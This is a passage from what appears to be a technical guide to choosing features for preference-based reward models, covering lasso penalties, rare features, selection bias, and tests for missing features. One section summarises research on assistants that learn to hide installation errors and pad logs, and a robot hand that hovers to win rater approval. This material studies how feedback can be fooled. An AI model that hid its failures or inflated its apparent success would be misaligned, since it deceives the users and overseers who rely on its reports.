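| SHP | 4.2% | 7.2% |

On rm-static, the number of features rises from about 92 with 800 pairs to 154 with 3,200. If only a few dozen features were relevant, we'd expect the number to level off. The growth suggests that many features matter a little, and that the fit adds them as λ falls. These tests measured only accuracy on new pairs, and Yao and colleagues left the effect of training a language model on a sparse reward to future work.

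Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, measured the resulting behaviour in simulated robots. They gave the robots random numbers as extra inputs, until 70% or 90% of all inputs were noise. At the 90% level, a running robot with 17 real inputs received 171 in total.

The R2N method uses dynamic sparse training, which changes a network's connections as it learns. The reward network starts with 80% of its input connections removed at random. After every 100 updates, R2N cuts the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient is largest, which is where a new connection would improve the fit fastest. A feature that loses its connections early can therefore regain them. R2N also uses dynamic sparse training for the networks that control the robot.

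R2N improved the final performance of three existing preference-learning methods in all five tasks, and it learned significantly faster than an L1-penalised version in four of them. But the comparison with L1 isn't quite fair, because the researchers applied L1 only to the reward network. When they restricted R2N to the reward network in the running task, it did significantly worse than the full method, so some of its advantage over L1 may come from applying it to the control networks too.

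The noise was also unrelated to the real inputs. In one test it had the same distribution as the real inputs, which made the task harder for R2N, but each value was still drawn independently. The noise features were therefore irrelevant but not spurious, as those terms are used here. The preferences came from a simulated teacher whose reward depended only on features included in the inputs, so the experiments can't show how well the method works when a relevant feature is missing.

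### Weak features

A sparsity penalty can't distinguish a feature with no effect from one whose effect is too small to detect. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, study an L1 penalty in a model that extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several options. Under their conditions, the penalty removes every irrelevant feature with high probability. For it to keep every relevant feature as well, the smallest of their true weights must be above a threshold that falls with more comparisons and rises with more relevant features.

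They simulated pairwise comparisons with 1,000 candidate features, of which 30 or 50 were relevant and equally important. The fit almost never kept an irrelevant feature, so whether it found the right list depended almost entirely on whether it kept all the relevant ones. The probability that it kept them all rose steeply from zero to one as the weights of the relevant features grew. The simulated features were independent, which makes irrelevant ones easier to exclude than in real answers.

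A feature can also look weak because it varies little. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, simulated 500 observations with 200 candidate features, five of which had a true weight of 1. When each feature had a standard deviation of 0.5, the lasso kept all five on average. When the standard deviation was 0.05, it kept almost none, although the weights were the same. They prove that, in linear regression, the lasso is likely to drop a feature if its weight times its standard deviation is small compared with the noise.

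When the penalty drops a feature, the remaining features absorb its effect, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. If the engineers use λ = 0.3 for the assistant and then refit the model on the one remaining feature without a penalty, correctness gets a weight of 1.75 instead of 2, because the weight now includes part of the negative effect of length. The model predicts almost as well as before, but it no longer penalises padding.

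### An irrelevant feature that stays

L1 can also fail to remove an irrelevant feature, and collecting more pairs doesn't solve this. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (2006), Zhao and Yu show that what they call the irrepresentable condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right features as data grow.

To check it, we regress each irrelevant feature on all the relevant ones, multiply each slope by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant feature's true weight, and add the results. Every total must lie between −1 and 1.

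Suppose two relevant features are independent of each other and both have positive weights. An irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Its slopes are both 0.6, so they add up to 1.2 and the condition fails. The penalty shrinks both relevant weights, which leaves part of each feature's effect unexplained. The irrelevant feature correlates with both unexplained parts, so raising its weight from zero reduces the loss at a rate of 1.2λ, while the penalty increases at a rate of only λ.

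If both relevant features have a true weight of 1 and λ is 0.1, the fit with unlimited data gives each of them a weight of 0.86 and the irrelevant feature a weight of 0.07. Lowering λ as the data grow shrinks the irrelevant feature's weight but doesn't reliably make it zero.

The signs matter too. If one of the true weights were negative, the slopes would cancel and L1 could remove the feature.

Bullet points narrowly pass the test in the assistant example, with slopes of 0.9 on correctness and 0 on length, for a total of 0.9. This is enough to keep them out of the model when data is unlimited. With 1,000 pairs, λ = 0.1 and noise with a variance of 3.3 in the person's reports, chance alone would bring them back in about a third of the time.

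These sums apply to linear regression. In a Bradley–Terry model, pairs with uncertain outcomes get more weight, so the slopes change. Liu, Lin and colleagues state their version of the condition using the curvature of the likelihood, which accounts for this weighting.

### Rare features

Some features rarely differ between two answers but matter a lot when they do. Suppose that in 1% of the assistant's pairs, exactly one answer contains a dangerous medical instruction. The feature difference is +1 or −1 in those pairs and 0 in the rest. An L1 penalty can discard this feature even if people reject the dangerous answer every time.

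This calculation uses the penalty from Yao and colleagues' frozen-network experiment, λ = 0.5/√n, though they did not apply it to this case. If the other features don't help predict which answer will win, the model gives each answer a 50% chance, and each pair can pull on the new feature's weight by at most 0.5. If only 1% of pairs involve the feature, the average pull is at most 0.005. The penalty is at least that large until n exceeds 10,000, so until then the fit drops the feature, whatever its true weight.

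The average pull is weaker when people are less consistent. The number of pairs at which it overtakes the penalty is approximately:

| Share of pairs in which the feature differs | True weight of size 1 | True weight of size 2 | True weight of size 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 470 | 170 | 100 |
| 1% | 47,000 | 17,000 | 10,300 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.03 million |

A feature that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many pairs. If the feature appears in 1% of pairs, the penalty can outweigh 100 unanimous judgments, and at 0.1% it can outweigh 1,000. The feature needs fewer pairs if the rest of the model favours the dangerous answers, because each rejection is then a larger prediction error and pushes the feature's weight away from zero more strongly. At 1%, if the model gave those answers an 80% chance of winning and people always rejected them, the feature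 could enter after about 3,900 pairs.

A stronger penalty makes the problem worse, but engineers may well need one. For a feature that differs by one unit in every pair, a penalty of 0.5/√n is only one standard error of the pull that chance produces, so an irrelevant feature would enter about a third of the time if the other features predicted little. Yao and colleagues' fits kept far fewer, presumably because the hidden numbers varied less than this or overlapped heavily. Keeping out nearly all of 2,048 irrelevant features that differ by one unit in every pair would take a penalty about four times as strong. The dangerous-instruction feature would then need more than 160,000 pairs to enter.

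Rescaling a feature to larger numbers reduces its L1 penalty, because the feature then needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The choice of scaling can therefore change which features the lasso keeps. Larsson and Wallin (2025) give an example in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*. On one of their datasets, the five features with the largest weights after standardising (dividing by the standard deviation) all got a weight of zero when each feature was divided by its largest absolute value instead.

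For features that are either present or absent, standardising removes the effect of rarity in ridge regression but not in the lasso. The lasso requires dividing each feature by its variance, which enlarges rare features more than standardising does but also makes the estimates more variable. These results assume linear regression with uncorrelated features.

We can see the trade-off with 800 pairs, of which eight differ in the dangerous-instruction feature. The penalty is again 0.5/√n, and the other features are uninformative:

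| Scaling of the rare feature | Size of true weight needed for the average pull to exceed the penalty | Chance of keeping a feature that is equally rare but irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No weight is enough | 0% |
| Divided by the standard deviation, 0.1 | 0.74 | 29% |
| Divided by the variance, 0.01 | 0.07 | 73% |

Eight comparisons contain little information, and rescaling the features can't add more. Wüthrich and Zhu similarly find that when λ is adjusted to the scale of the features, rescaling doesn't change which ones the lasso drops. The decision to keep or drop a rare but serious feature shouldn't depend on a general-purpose penalty.

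### Why intervals after selection are too narrow

After L1 has chosen the features, engineers often refit the model without the penalty and report ordinary confidence intervals. The formula for these intervals assumes the feature list was fixed before anyone saw the data, but the same random variation that made a feature look important also helped it get selected.

If an irrelevant feature is unrelated to the others and the penalty equals one standard error of its pull, the fit keeps the feature 32% of the time. After refitting, the 95% interval excludes zero in about 16% of the runs that keep it, compared with the 5% that the engineers expect. If they double the penalty, the fit keeps the feature less than 5% of the time, but the interval then excludes zero in every run that keeps it, which makes the feature look convincing.

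The engineers can avoid this by choosing the features on half of the pairs and computing the intervals on the other half, because the chance patterns that influenced the choice don't carry over to the second half. Each step then has only half the data, and the split doesn't correct the bias from relevant features that the penalty dropped. If length were missing, an interval for the weight on correctness would still be centered around 1.75.

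### Selecting twice

The economists Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen proposed a way to protect one weight of interest from omissions. Wüthrich and Zhu describe the method, known as double selection or post double lasso, for linear regression. Suppose the engineers want to know the weight on length and have many other candidate features. They would:

1. use the lasso to predict the person's judgments from the other features, leaving out length
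2. use the lasso to predict length from the same features
3. fit an unpenalised regression on length and every feature that either lasso kept

Suppose the lasso in step 1 misses a feature with a weight of 0.1 and a slope on length of 0.5. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving it out would bias the weight on length by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, more than twice the standard error of about 0.02 with 10,000 pairs. But step 2 will probably select a feature so closely related to length. A feature that both steps miss is likely to have a small weight and a small slope, which makes the bias even smaller.

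Omitting a feature from a Bradley–Terry model shrinks the weights of the remaining features, but only by about 0.2% if the omitted feature has a weight of 0.1. Omitting many such features could have a larger effect.

Wüthrich and Zhu show that double selection can still fail when both steps miss the same relevant features. In one simulation with 500 observations, five features affected both the outcome and the variable of interest, whose true effect was zero. When the five features varied little, both steps usually missed all of them, and the estimated effect was far from zero relative to its standard deviation. The problem also occurred with 10,000 observations and 4,000 candidate features.

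They also used real data on 9,915 American households to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects wealth. The estimate was $35,670 with no other variables in the regression, $6,752 with 167 control variables, and $6,624 with double selection. Double selection therefore removed most of the bias in the full dataset, but in random subsamples of 400 to 1,600 households its bias was often large and depended heavily on λ.

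When there are fewer candidates than observations, Wüthrich and Zhu recommend considering a regression that includes every candidate and uses standard errors designed for many variables. In their simulations, this regression gave unbiased estimates and reliable intervals, though the intervals were somewhat wider than those from double selection. For a reward model with 50 candidate features and 10,000 pairs, it may be better to keep all 50.

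### A procedure for selecting features

Before fitting the model, the engineers should count the pairs in which the two answers differ on each candidate feature. A sparsity penalty isn't a useful test of a feature that differs in only eight pairs, however the engineers scale it. They can collect more pairs that differ in this feature, or decide on other grounds whether to include it. They should also standardise the remaining features so that the result doesn't depend on whether someone measured length in words or characters.

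Next, they should exempt from the penalty any feature they have good reason to think relevant. For the assistant, these would include correctness and dangerous instructions. The sum of absolute weights in the formula then leaves these features out. Liu, Lin and colleagues use this approach to predict horse races. They penalise the weights on 2,879 features of the horses, jockeys and races, but not the weight on each horse's ability score. Their model picked the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.6% for ability scores alone and 16.2% for all the features without selection.

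An exempt feature may still have too little data for a reliable weight. If the true weight on dangerous instructions is −2, there is a 36% chance that people will reject the dangerous answer in all eight pairs. Without a penalty, the fitted weight would then go to negative infinity. A small ridge penalty on the exempt features prevents this without removing any of them. The interval around the weight should remain wide, because the data provide little information about how much the feature matters.

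To choose λ, engineers often hold back part of the data, fit the model at several penalty strengths, and keep the one that predicts the held-back choices best. This is reasonable if prediction is the goal, but Wüthrich and Zhu found that it can select many irrelevant features. It also gives almost no weight to rare features. If the other features are uninformative, a feature that differs in 1% of pairs can raise overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Engineers should therefore check which features are selected over a range of penalty strengths. Wüthrich and Zhu suggest a rule of thumb: a double-selection estimate may be reliable if it barely changes when λ goes above its recommended value.

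The engineers should also repeat the selection on many random halves of the data and record how often each feature survives. If a few raters supplied many of the pairs, each rater's pairs should stay together in one half, since otherwise both halves will reflect the same unusual tastes. When two features are nearly identical, the fit may keep one of them in almost every run but switch between them, so that each survives only about half the time. The engineers should count how often at least one of the two survives before concluding that neither matters. A feature that survives every time isn't necessarily relevant, because a spurious feature that stands in for a missing one will survive too.

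Finally, the engineers should refit the chosen and exempt features without the L1 penalty, to undo its shrinkage. With λ = 0.1, this moves the assistant's weights from 1.80 and −0.30 back to 2 and −0.5. They should compute intervals for the weights from fresh pairs, including an interval for each dropped feature when it is added back on its own. If the interval for length runs from −0.05 to 0.05, leaving length out is probably safe. If it runs from −3 to 1, they don't know whether people care about length, and they shouldn't record its weight as zero.

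## How to tell that a feature is missing

A selection procedure can only test features that someone has listed. If the engineers never listed correctness, the procedure can't select it at any penalty strength, and no confidence interval will show that it matters.

A Bayesian posterior over a reward model's weights only compares the possible weights with each other, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. To detect a missing feature, engineers have to measure how well even the best weights explain people's choices and compare that with a rough estimate of how well a complete model would do.

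### Estimating β along with the weights

Bobu and colleagues use the rationality parameter, β, to tell whether a feature is missing. They introduced the method in 2018 for people who push a robot arm to correct its movement, and extended it in 2020 to people who demonstrate a whole movement. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but this method estimates it together with the reward model's weights.

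Since β can't be separated from the overall size of the weights using choices alone, the method requires the squared weights to add up to 1. The weights then describe only the relative importance of the features, and β describes how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights.

The robot gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of its features, and assumes that people tend to choose cheap paths:

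P(path) = e^(−β × cost of the path) / (sum of e^(−β × cost) over all possible paths)

For demonstrations, the calculation has four steps:

1. List the candidate values. The experiments used 19 sets of weights on three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which makes 171 combinations.
2. Generate 1,500 varied paths to stand in for all the paths the person could have shown.
3. Start with equal probabilities for the 171 combinations. Multiply each by the probability it gives to the demonstration, then rescale them to add up to 1.
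4. Find the most probable β for each set of weights. If it is below a chosen threshold for every set, conclude that a feature may be missing.

When β is near zero, all paths are about equally likely, so the demonstration has a probability of about 1 in 1,500 whatever the weights are. A high β concentrates the probability on the best paths under the given weights, which makes the demonstration much more probable if it is one of them and much less probable if it isn't. A high β therefore fits the demonstration well only if some set of weights makes the demonstration look nearly optimal.

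The robot can respond to a low β by stopping to ask what the person meant, or by disregarding the demonstration. It disregards the demonstration automatically if all the probability moves to β = 0. Every set of weights then explains the demonstration equally badly, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

We can calculate the same quantity for the assistant. If the squared weights have to add up to 1, β is the square root of the sum of the squares of the ordinary fitted weights:

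| Features in the model | Fitted weights | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness, length, bullet points | 2, −0.5, 0 | 2.06 |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Length, bullet points | −0.23, 1.5 | 1.5 |

Omitting correctness reduces β by 84% if length is the only feature left. If the model also includes bullet points, β falls by only about a quarter, because they are a good substitute for correctness in these data. The engineers would also need a value to compare β with, since they don't know that a complete model would give 2.06.

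### Experiments with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop.

When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features, β was low for every set of weights, both for a single demonstration and for all 12 together.

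The researchers then repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some people's paths happened to avoid both their bodies and the laptop, and from such a path the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop and still gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the laptop explanation had a somewhat higher β than the others, but lower than when people were deliberately avoiding the laptop.

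In the last task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot did have this feature, which it calculated by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path. The best path by that measure drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like poor evidence for any weights, and the robot identified the correct ones only when it combined all 12. So a low β can mean that the engineers defined a feature differently from how people think of it.

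For corrections, the robot has to estimate β while the person is still pushing. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares this with the actual push. If someone pushes hard sideways and the cup also moves slightly closer to the table, the push was an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the person probably wanted something else. The more the actual push exceeds the smallest one, the lower the estimated β.

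Another 12 people each pushed the arm to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting. When it lacked that feature, their pushes still noticeably changed the features it knew, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't mean to teach it.

Another 12 people then compared the method with one that keeps β fixed. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each kind. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. The two methods didn't differ significantly when the feature was present,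 although a small difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people.

In the tasks with a missing feature, the robot improved because it stopped changing its other behaviour in response to pushes that its features couldn't explain. It still did not learn to hold the cup upright.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for feature traces when β falls below a threshold. A feature trace is a movement that starts where the missing feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

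The feature should fall steadily along a trace, so any two points on it form a comparison. Traces in the robot experiments had 39 points on average, and a trace of that length gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, applied here to feature values instead of rewards. Training also encourages all traces to start at similar values to one another, and likewise to end at similar values.

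The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to update the weights.

The researchers compared learning from traces with learning the whole reward from demonstrations, on three tasks that each had one feature missing. An expert supplied up to 10 traces for the first method and up to 10 demonstrations for the second. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more points. Their error also fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while more demonstrations brought no such improvement.

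Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using 10 traces for each. Their features were slightly worse than an expert's but far better than untrained ones. Rewards built from these features still beat rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

These experiments test teaching a missing feature more than detecting that one is missing, because the researchers had removed a known feature and told participants what to teach. A person who knows only that something feels wrong may not be able to produce a trace. Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to teach this way. They also had trouble training on the arm's positions and orientations together, because of misleading correlations between the inputs. They therefore used only one or the other for each feature, which in effect removed many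 of the irrelevant inputs in advance.

Both papers are early work with short feature lists, and neither used chatbots. Merker, Walker and Bobu's 2026 papers deal with underspecified features rather than missing ones. Other researchers have since studied features that the people giving feedback cannot see.

### Comparing raters with each other

A low β in preference data is hard to interpret because it can come from careless raters as well as from a missing feature. Suppose another person cares only about length, mildly likes long answers and chooses carelessly, with a true weight of 0.33. A length-only model would fit this person perfectly with a β of 0.33, the same as when correctness is missing.

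Careless rating and a missing feature look different if several people judge the same pairs. Careless raters disagree with one another as well as with the model. When a feature is missing, raters who care about it agree with one another more often than the model predicts.

The clearest test uses matched pairs, in which the two answers are equal on every feature in the model. The model gives both answers the same reward, so it predicts that each wins half the time and that two raters agree half the time. The engineers have two raters judge each pair independently and count how often they agree.

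When the assistant's model omits correctness, a matched pair is two answers of equal length. If one answer is one unit more correct than the other, each rater picks it with probability 0.88, so two raters agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. Across all matched pairs, the gap in correctness has a variance of 0.75, and two raters agree 67% of the time on average.

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. The last column shows roughly how many pairs, each judged by two raters, a test at the 5% level would need to detect the excess agreement 80% of the time. These figures are all calculated from the invented example.

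| Features in the model | Agreement predicted on matched pairs | Actual agreement | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 50% | 67% | 65 |
| Length, bullet points | 50% | 57% | 430 |
| Checker's score, length, bullet points | 50% | 54% | 1,000 |
| Correctness, length | 50% | 50% | – |

The last model omits bullet points, which raters don't care about, so the test has nothing to detect. The third row uses the checker's score from the earlier example, which measures correctness imperfectly. The test can therefore show that a listed feature poorly measures what people care about, although this takes many pairs.

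The test needs fewer judgments in total when more raters judge each pair. Five raters give ten comparisons between raters for each pair, so about 50 pairs would be enough for the second row, which takes 250 judgments instead of 860.

The test also works with flexible models. If two answers have identical features, every formula based on those features gives them the same reward, whether it is a weighted sum or a neural network. Excess agreement on matched pairs therefore can't come from using the wrong formula. By contrast, Bobu and colleagues describe flexible models as a fundamental problem for their own method, because a model with enough freedom may explain almost any single demonstration, so only many varied demonstrations can expose a missing feature.

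Exact matches are rare when the list of features is long. Engineers can instead use near matches, or even all the pairs, and compare the raters' actual agreement rate with the average of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the model's probability that the first answer wins. Across all pairs in the assistant example, the length-only model predicts 51% agreement, but the raters agree 68% of the time. On pairs that aren't matched, however, the difference could also come from a wrong formula, such as one that is linear in length when people like medium-length answers best.

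The engineers should shuffle the order of the two answers separately for each rater. If both raters see the same answer first and tend to pick the first one, they will agree more than half the time even if no feature is missing. Raters also shouldn't see each other's choices.

This test can miss an omitted feature when raters have opposite tastes. Suppose half of them want formal answers, with a weight of 2, and the other half dislike them just as much. On a matched pair in which one answer is a unit more formal, two raters from the same group agree 79% of the time and two from different groups agree 21% of the time. With raters drawn at random from a large pool, average agreement is exactly 50%.

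To find such a feature, engineers can show the same rater the same pair again a few weeks later. A rater from either group would repeat the earlier choice 79% of the time, or more often if they remember it. If the same people judge many pairs, engineers can also calculate agreement between every two raters, which would show two groups, with raters agreeing within each group and disagreeing across groups.

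### Checking predictions in subgroups

Excess agreement shows that something is missing but not what it is. Engineers can look for the missing feature by checking the model's calibration, meaning whether answers it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The length-only model passes this check on the data as a whole, because it predicts the right share of wins at almost every length gap. It fails when the engineers divide the pairs by a feature it lacks.

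Suppose an expert checks a few hundred pairs and records which answer is more correct. The results would be approximately:

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Predicted wins for the longer answer | Actual wins for the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer is more correct | 67% | 57% | 74% |
| Longer answer is less correct | 33% | 55% | 22% |
| All pairs | 100% | 56% | 56% |

The errors in the two groups cancel, so the overall figures look perfect. Dividing the pairs by rater can be just as informative. In the earlier example where one rater in five reads on a tiny screen, the pooled model would predict far too many wins for long answers among those raters.

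This check depends on someone guessing how to divide the pairs, though the guess doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the missing feature is correctness, and the assistant makes more mistakes in chemistry than in history. The engineers could divide the pairs by subject, then by whether each answer came from the older or newer version of the assistant, and see a pattern that leads them to correctness. They should confirm any pattern on new pairs, because if they try 40 unrelated groupings of a correct model and test each at the 5% level, about two will show an error by chance.

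### Features the raters cannot see

If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, correctness has no effect on their choices, and the tests described so far won't show that it is missing. β stays high, raters agree about as often as the model predicts, and the model may be well calibrated in every subgroup, including those defined by an expert's correctness labels. Even if the engineers included an exact measure of correctness among the candidate features, the fit would give it a weight near zero, and a sparsity penalty would drop it as irrelevant.

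*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It assumes that raters see only part of what the AI did, form a belief about the rest, and choose according to the value they expect under that belief. If what the rater sees is fully determined by what the AI did, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this expected value and treats it as the true value.

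One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the user and a failed one −5. A short log without errors could mean either, and the rater thinks it means success 70% of the time, so the rater gives it an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. The assistant can also write a long log that proves success, but having to read it reduces the value to the user by 1.

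| What the assistant does | True value | Value according to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds and writes a short log | 5 | 2 |
| Succeeds and writes a long log | 4 | 4 |
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | 2 |

An assistant trained on the rater's values hides its failures and writes needlessly long logs about its successes. Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if observations are deterministic, any suboptimal behaviour RLHF produces must show at least one of the two relative to optimal behaviour.

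The value a rater assigns to an assistant equals its true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. If the trained assistant has a lower true value than the best possible one but looks at least as good to the rater, the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best one.

The gap would disappear on average if the rater knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors, because the rater would then trust short logs the right amount. Lang and colleagues consider such exact knowledge unrealistic. A rater's trust may have been reasonable when rating began, but training makes hidden errors more common.

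*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper suggests interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If we know that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, we can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and not reward the hand for hovering in front of the ball.

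Their method separates the features an option has from the features the rater believes it has. The rater's score is calculated by multiplying the value of each believed feature by its weight and adding the results. One of their examples uses four features of computer code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table uses their feature values and adds scores based on true weights of −5, −2, 1 and 3, which are invented.

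| Code | Vulnerability, as the rater believes | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rater's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (actually 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

We can work out from A to D alone that validity is worth 3, syntax errors −2 and simplicity 1. The weight on vulnerabilities could be anything, because the rater never believed that any of these four had a vulnerability. If the weight were positive, training would encourage vulnerabilities. Adding E, where the rater notices the vulnerability, fixes the weight at −5. We can then correct the score of D from 3 to −2, even though the rater never found its vulnerability.

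A model that used the actual features and ignored the rater's beliefs would treat D and E as identical code with different scores. The best it could do is average the two scores, which gives vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5. If raters notice a flaw half the time, the model therefore penalizes it half as much as it should. Engineers at least have some evidence of such a flaw in their data, while a flaw that nobody ever notices leaves none.

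Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true value of every option if the features raters believe they see in the examples are varied enough. In particular, raters must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. The proof assumes that we know what raters believe about each example, which is much harder to learn than what they chose. Lang and Forré propose using one AI model to represent what actually happened and another, perhaps an earlier and less capable version of the first, to represent what a typical rater would notice. They call this part of the proposal speculative and have not tested it.

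A company that trains a chatbot can check for hidden features by giving some raters more information. Ordinary raters could judge a sample of pairs, and specialists could then judge the same pairs with more time, reference books and access to everything the assistant did. If the specialists agree with one another but often disagree with the ordinary raters, the extra information probably revealed something relevant. This check misses whatever the specialists can't see, and their choices may also differ because they have different tastes. Asking the specialists to explain their choices, and then showing the ordinary raters the same information, would help to tell whether information or taste caused the disagreement.

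## Asking people about features

An underspecified feature, which the data barely cover, can be hard to tell from an irrelevant one, because either can end up with a weight near zero. More data of the same kind won't quickly show which it is, but asking people about the feature might.

### Asking for reasons

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, have people compare two options as usual, then judge which is better on each feature and describe which features decided their choice. The method assumes that the features people don't mention didn't matter to their choice.

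Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B because it is more correct. Answer A is also longer and has more bullet points, but the person mentions neither. The method makes three new pairs by swapping the two answers' lengths, their numbers of bullet points, or both, and records A as the winner each time. Each pair in which the longer answer wins now has a matching pair in which the longer answer loses. If nobody mentions length, its fitted weight is exactly zero.

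The number of extra pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. If two options differ in six features and the person names one, a single choice yields up to 31 extra pairs. Naming three yields up to seven, and naming all six yields none. The extra pairs aren't independent evidence, so counting them as separate choices would make uncertainty intervals far too narrow.

Peng and colleagues swap an unmentioned feature's values only between the two answers in the pair. If both answers are equally long, swapping their lengths changes nothing, so the method doesn't treat length as irrelevant just because the person didn't mention it. They also considered giving an unmentioned feature any possible value, but this would assume that the feature never matters.

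They tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. A simulated person cared about one, three or all six of them. They measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom. Ordinary comparisons alone did worst. Adding either the feature judgments or the swapped pairs helped, and using both produced an accurate reward from the fewest examples. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as we would expect from the number of possible swaps.

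The simulated person always named the right features. To test messier answers, Peng and colleagues used descriptions of flight preferences written by real people. They had the language model GPT-4 match each description to features on a list of eight. The full method still needed fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone.

Thirty-six people also judged the mushrooms, with 12 answering each of three kinds of question. The results resembled those of the simulation. People who judged every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms. People who also described their reasons did not differ significantly from the comparison group on either measure. This is odd because they had the most to do, but with groups of 12 it could be chance.

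The researchers gave participants a formula for tastiness and trained them to use it rather than their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can name the features in a formula they were given, but not whether they can name the reasons for their own choices.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each with nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and weights fitted to the choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

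About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from their choices.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, is less encouraging. Two measures of how much each attribute mattered had an average correlation of only 0.39. About 16% of the participants' choices would have been different if they had followed their stated weights instead of the weights inferred from their choices.

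A stated reason is therefore useful evidence that a feature matters, but not mentioning a feature is weaker evidence that it doesn't. The assistant's user gives correctness four times as much weight as length and might mention only correctness. Swapping lengths would then have the same effect as removing length from the model, so the reward would no longer penalise padding. Engineers should ask about a feature by name before treating it as irrelevant.

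### Finding what a teacher neglected

People who teach a robot by demonstration don't usually give reasons for their movements, but the movements contain clues to those reasons. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues start from the observation that a feature the person is controlling varies little across demonstrations. In their coffee-cup example, the cup's angle barely changes, while its distance from the laptop varies widely.

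What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for its variance when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when she doesn't. The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × product over features of P(variance | neglected or attended to)

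Each feature's variance has a probability under each of the two distributions, and the set determines which probability to use. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is six times as probable for a demonstrator who neglects the laptop as for one who attends to it. If neglect and attention were initially equally likely, the probability of neglect rises to 6/7, or about 86%. The calculation treats the features as independent, although in practice they are often correlated.

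A person who doesn't care about the laptop will also vary her distance from it. So the robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. If she cares about the laptop, she should now handle the distance consistently. If the distance still varies widely when she is attending to it, its weight is probably near zero.

To use this information, the fit has to treat the original and new demonstrations differently. Each feature has its own β. The β for laptop distance is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones, and the reverse holds for the other features. The original demonstrations then determine the weight on cup angle, and the new ones determine the weight on laptop distance.

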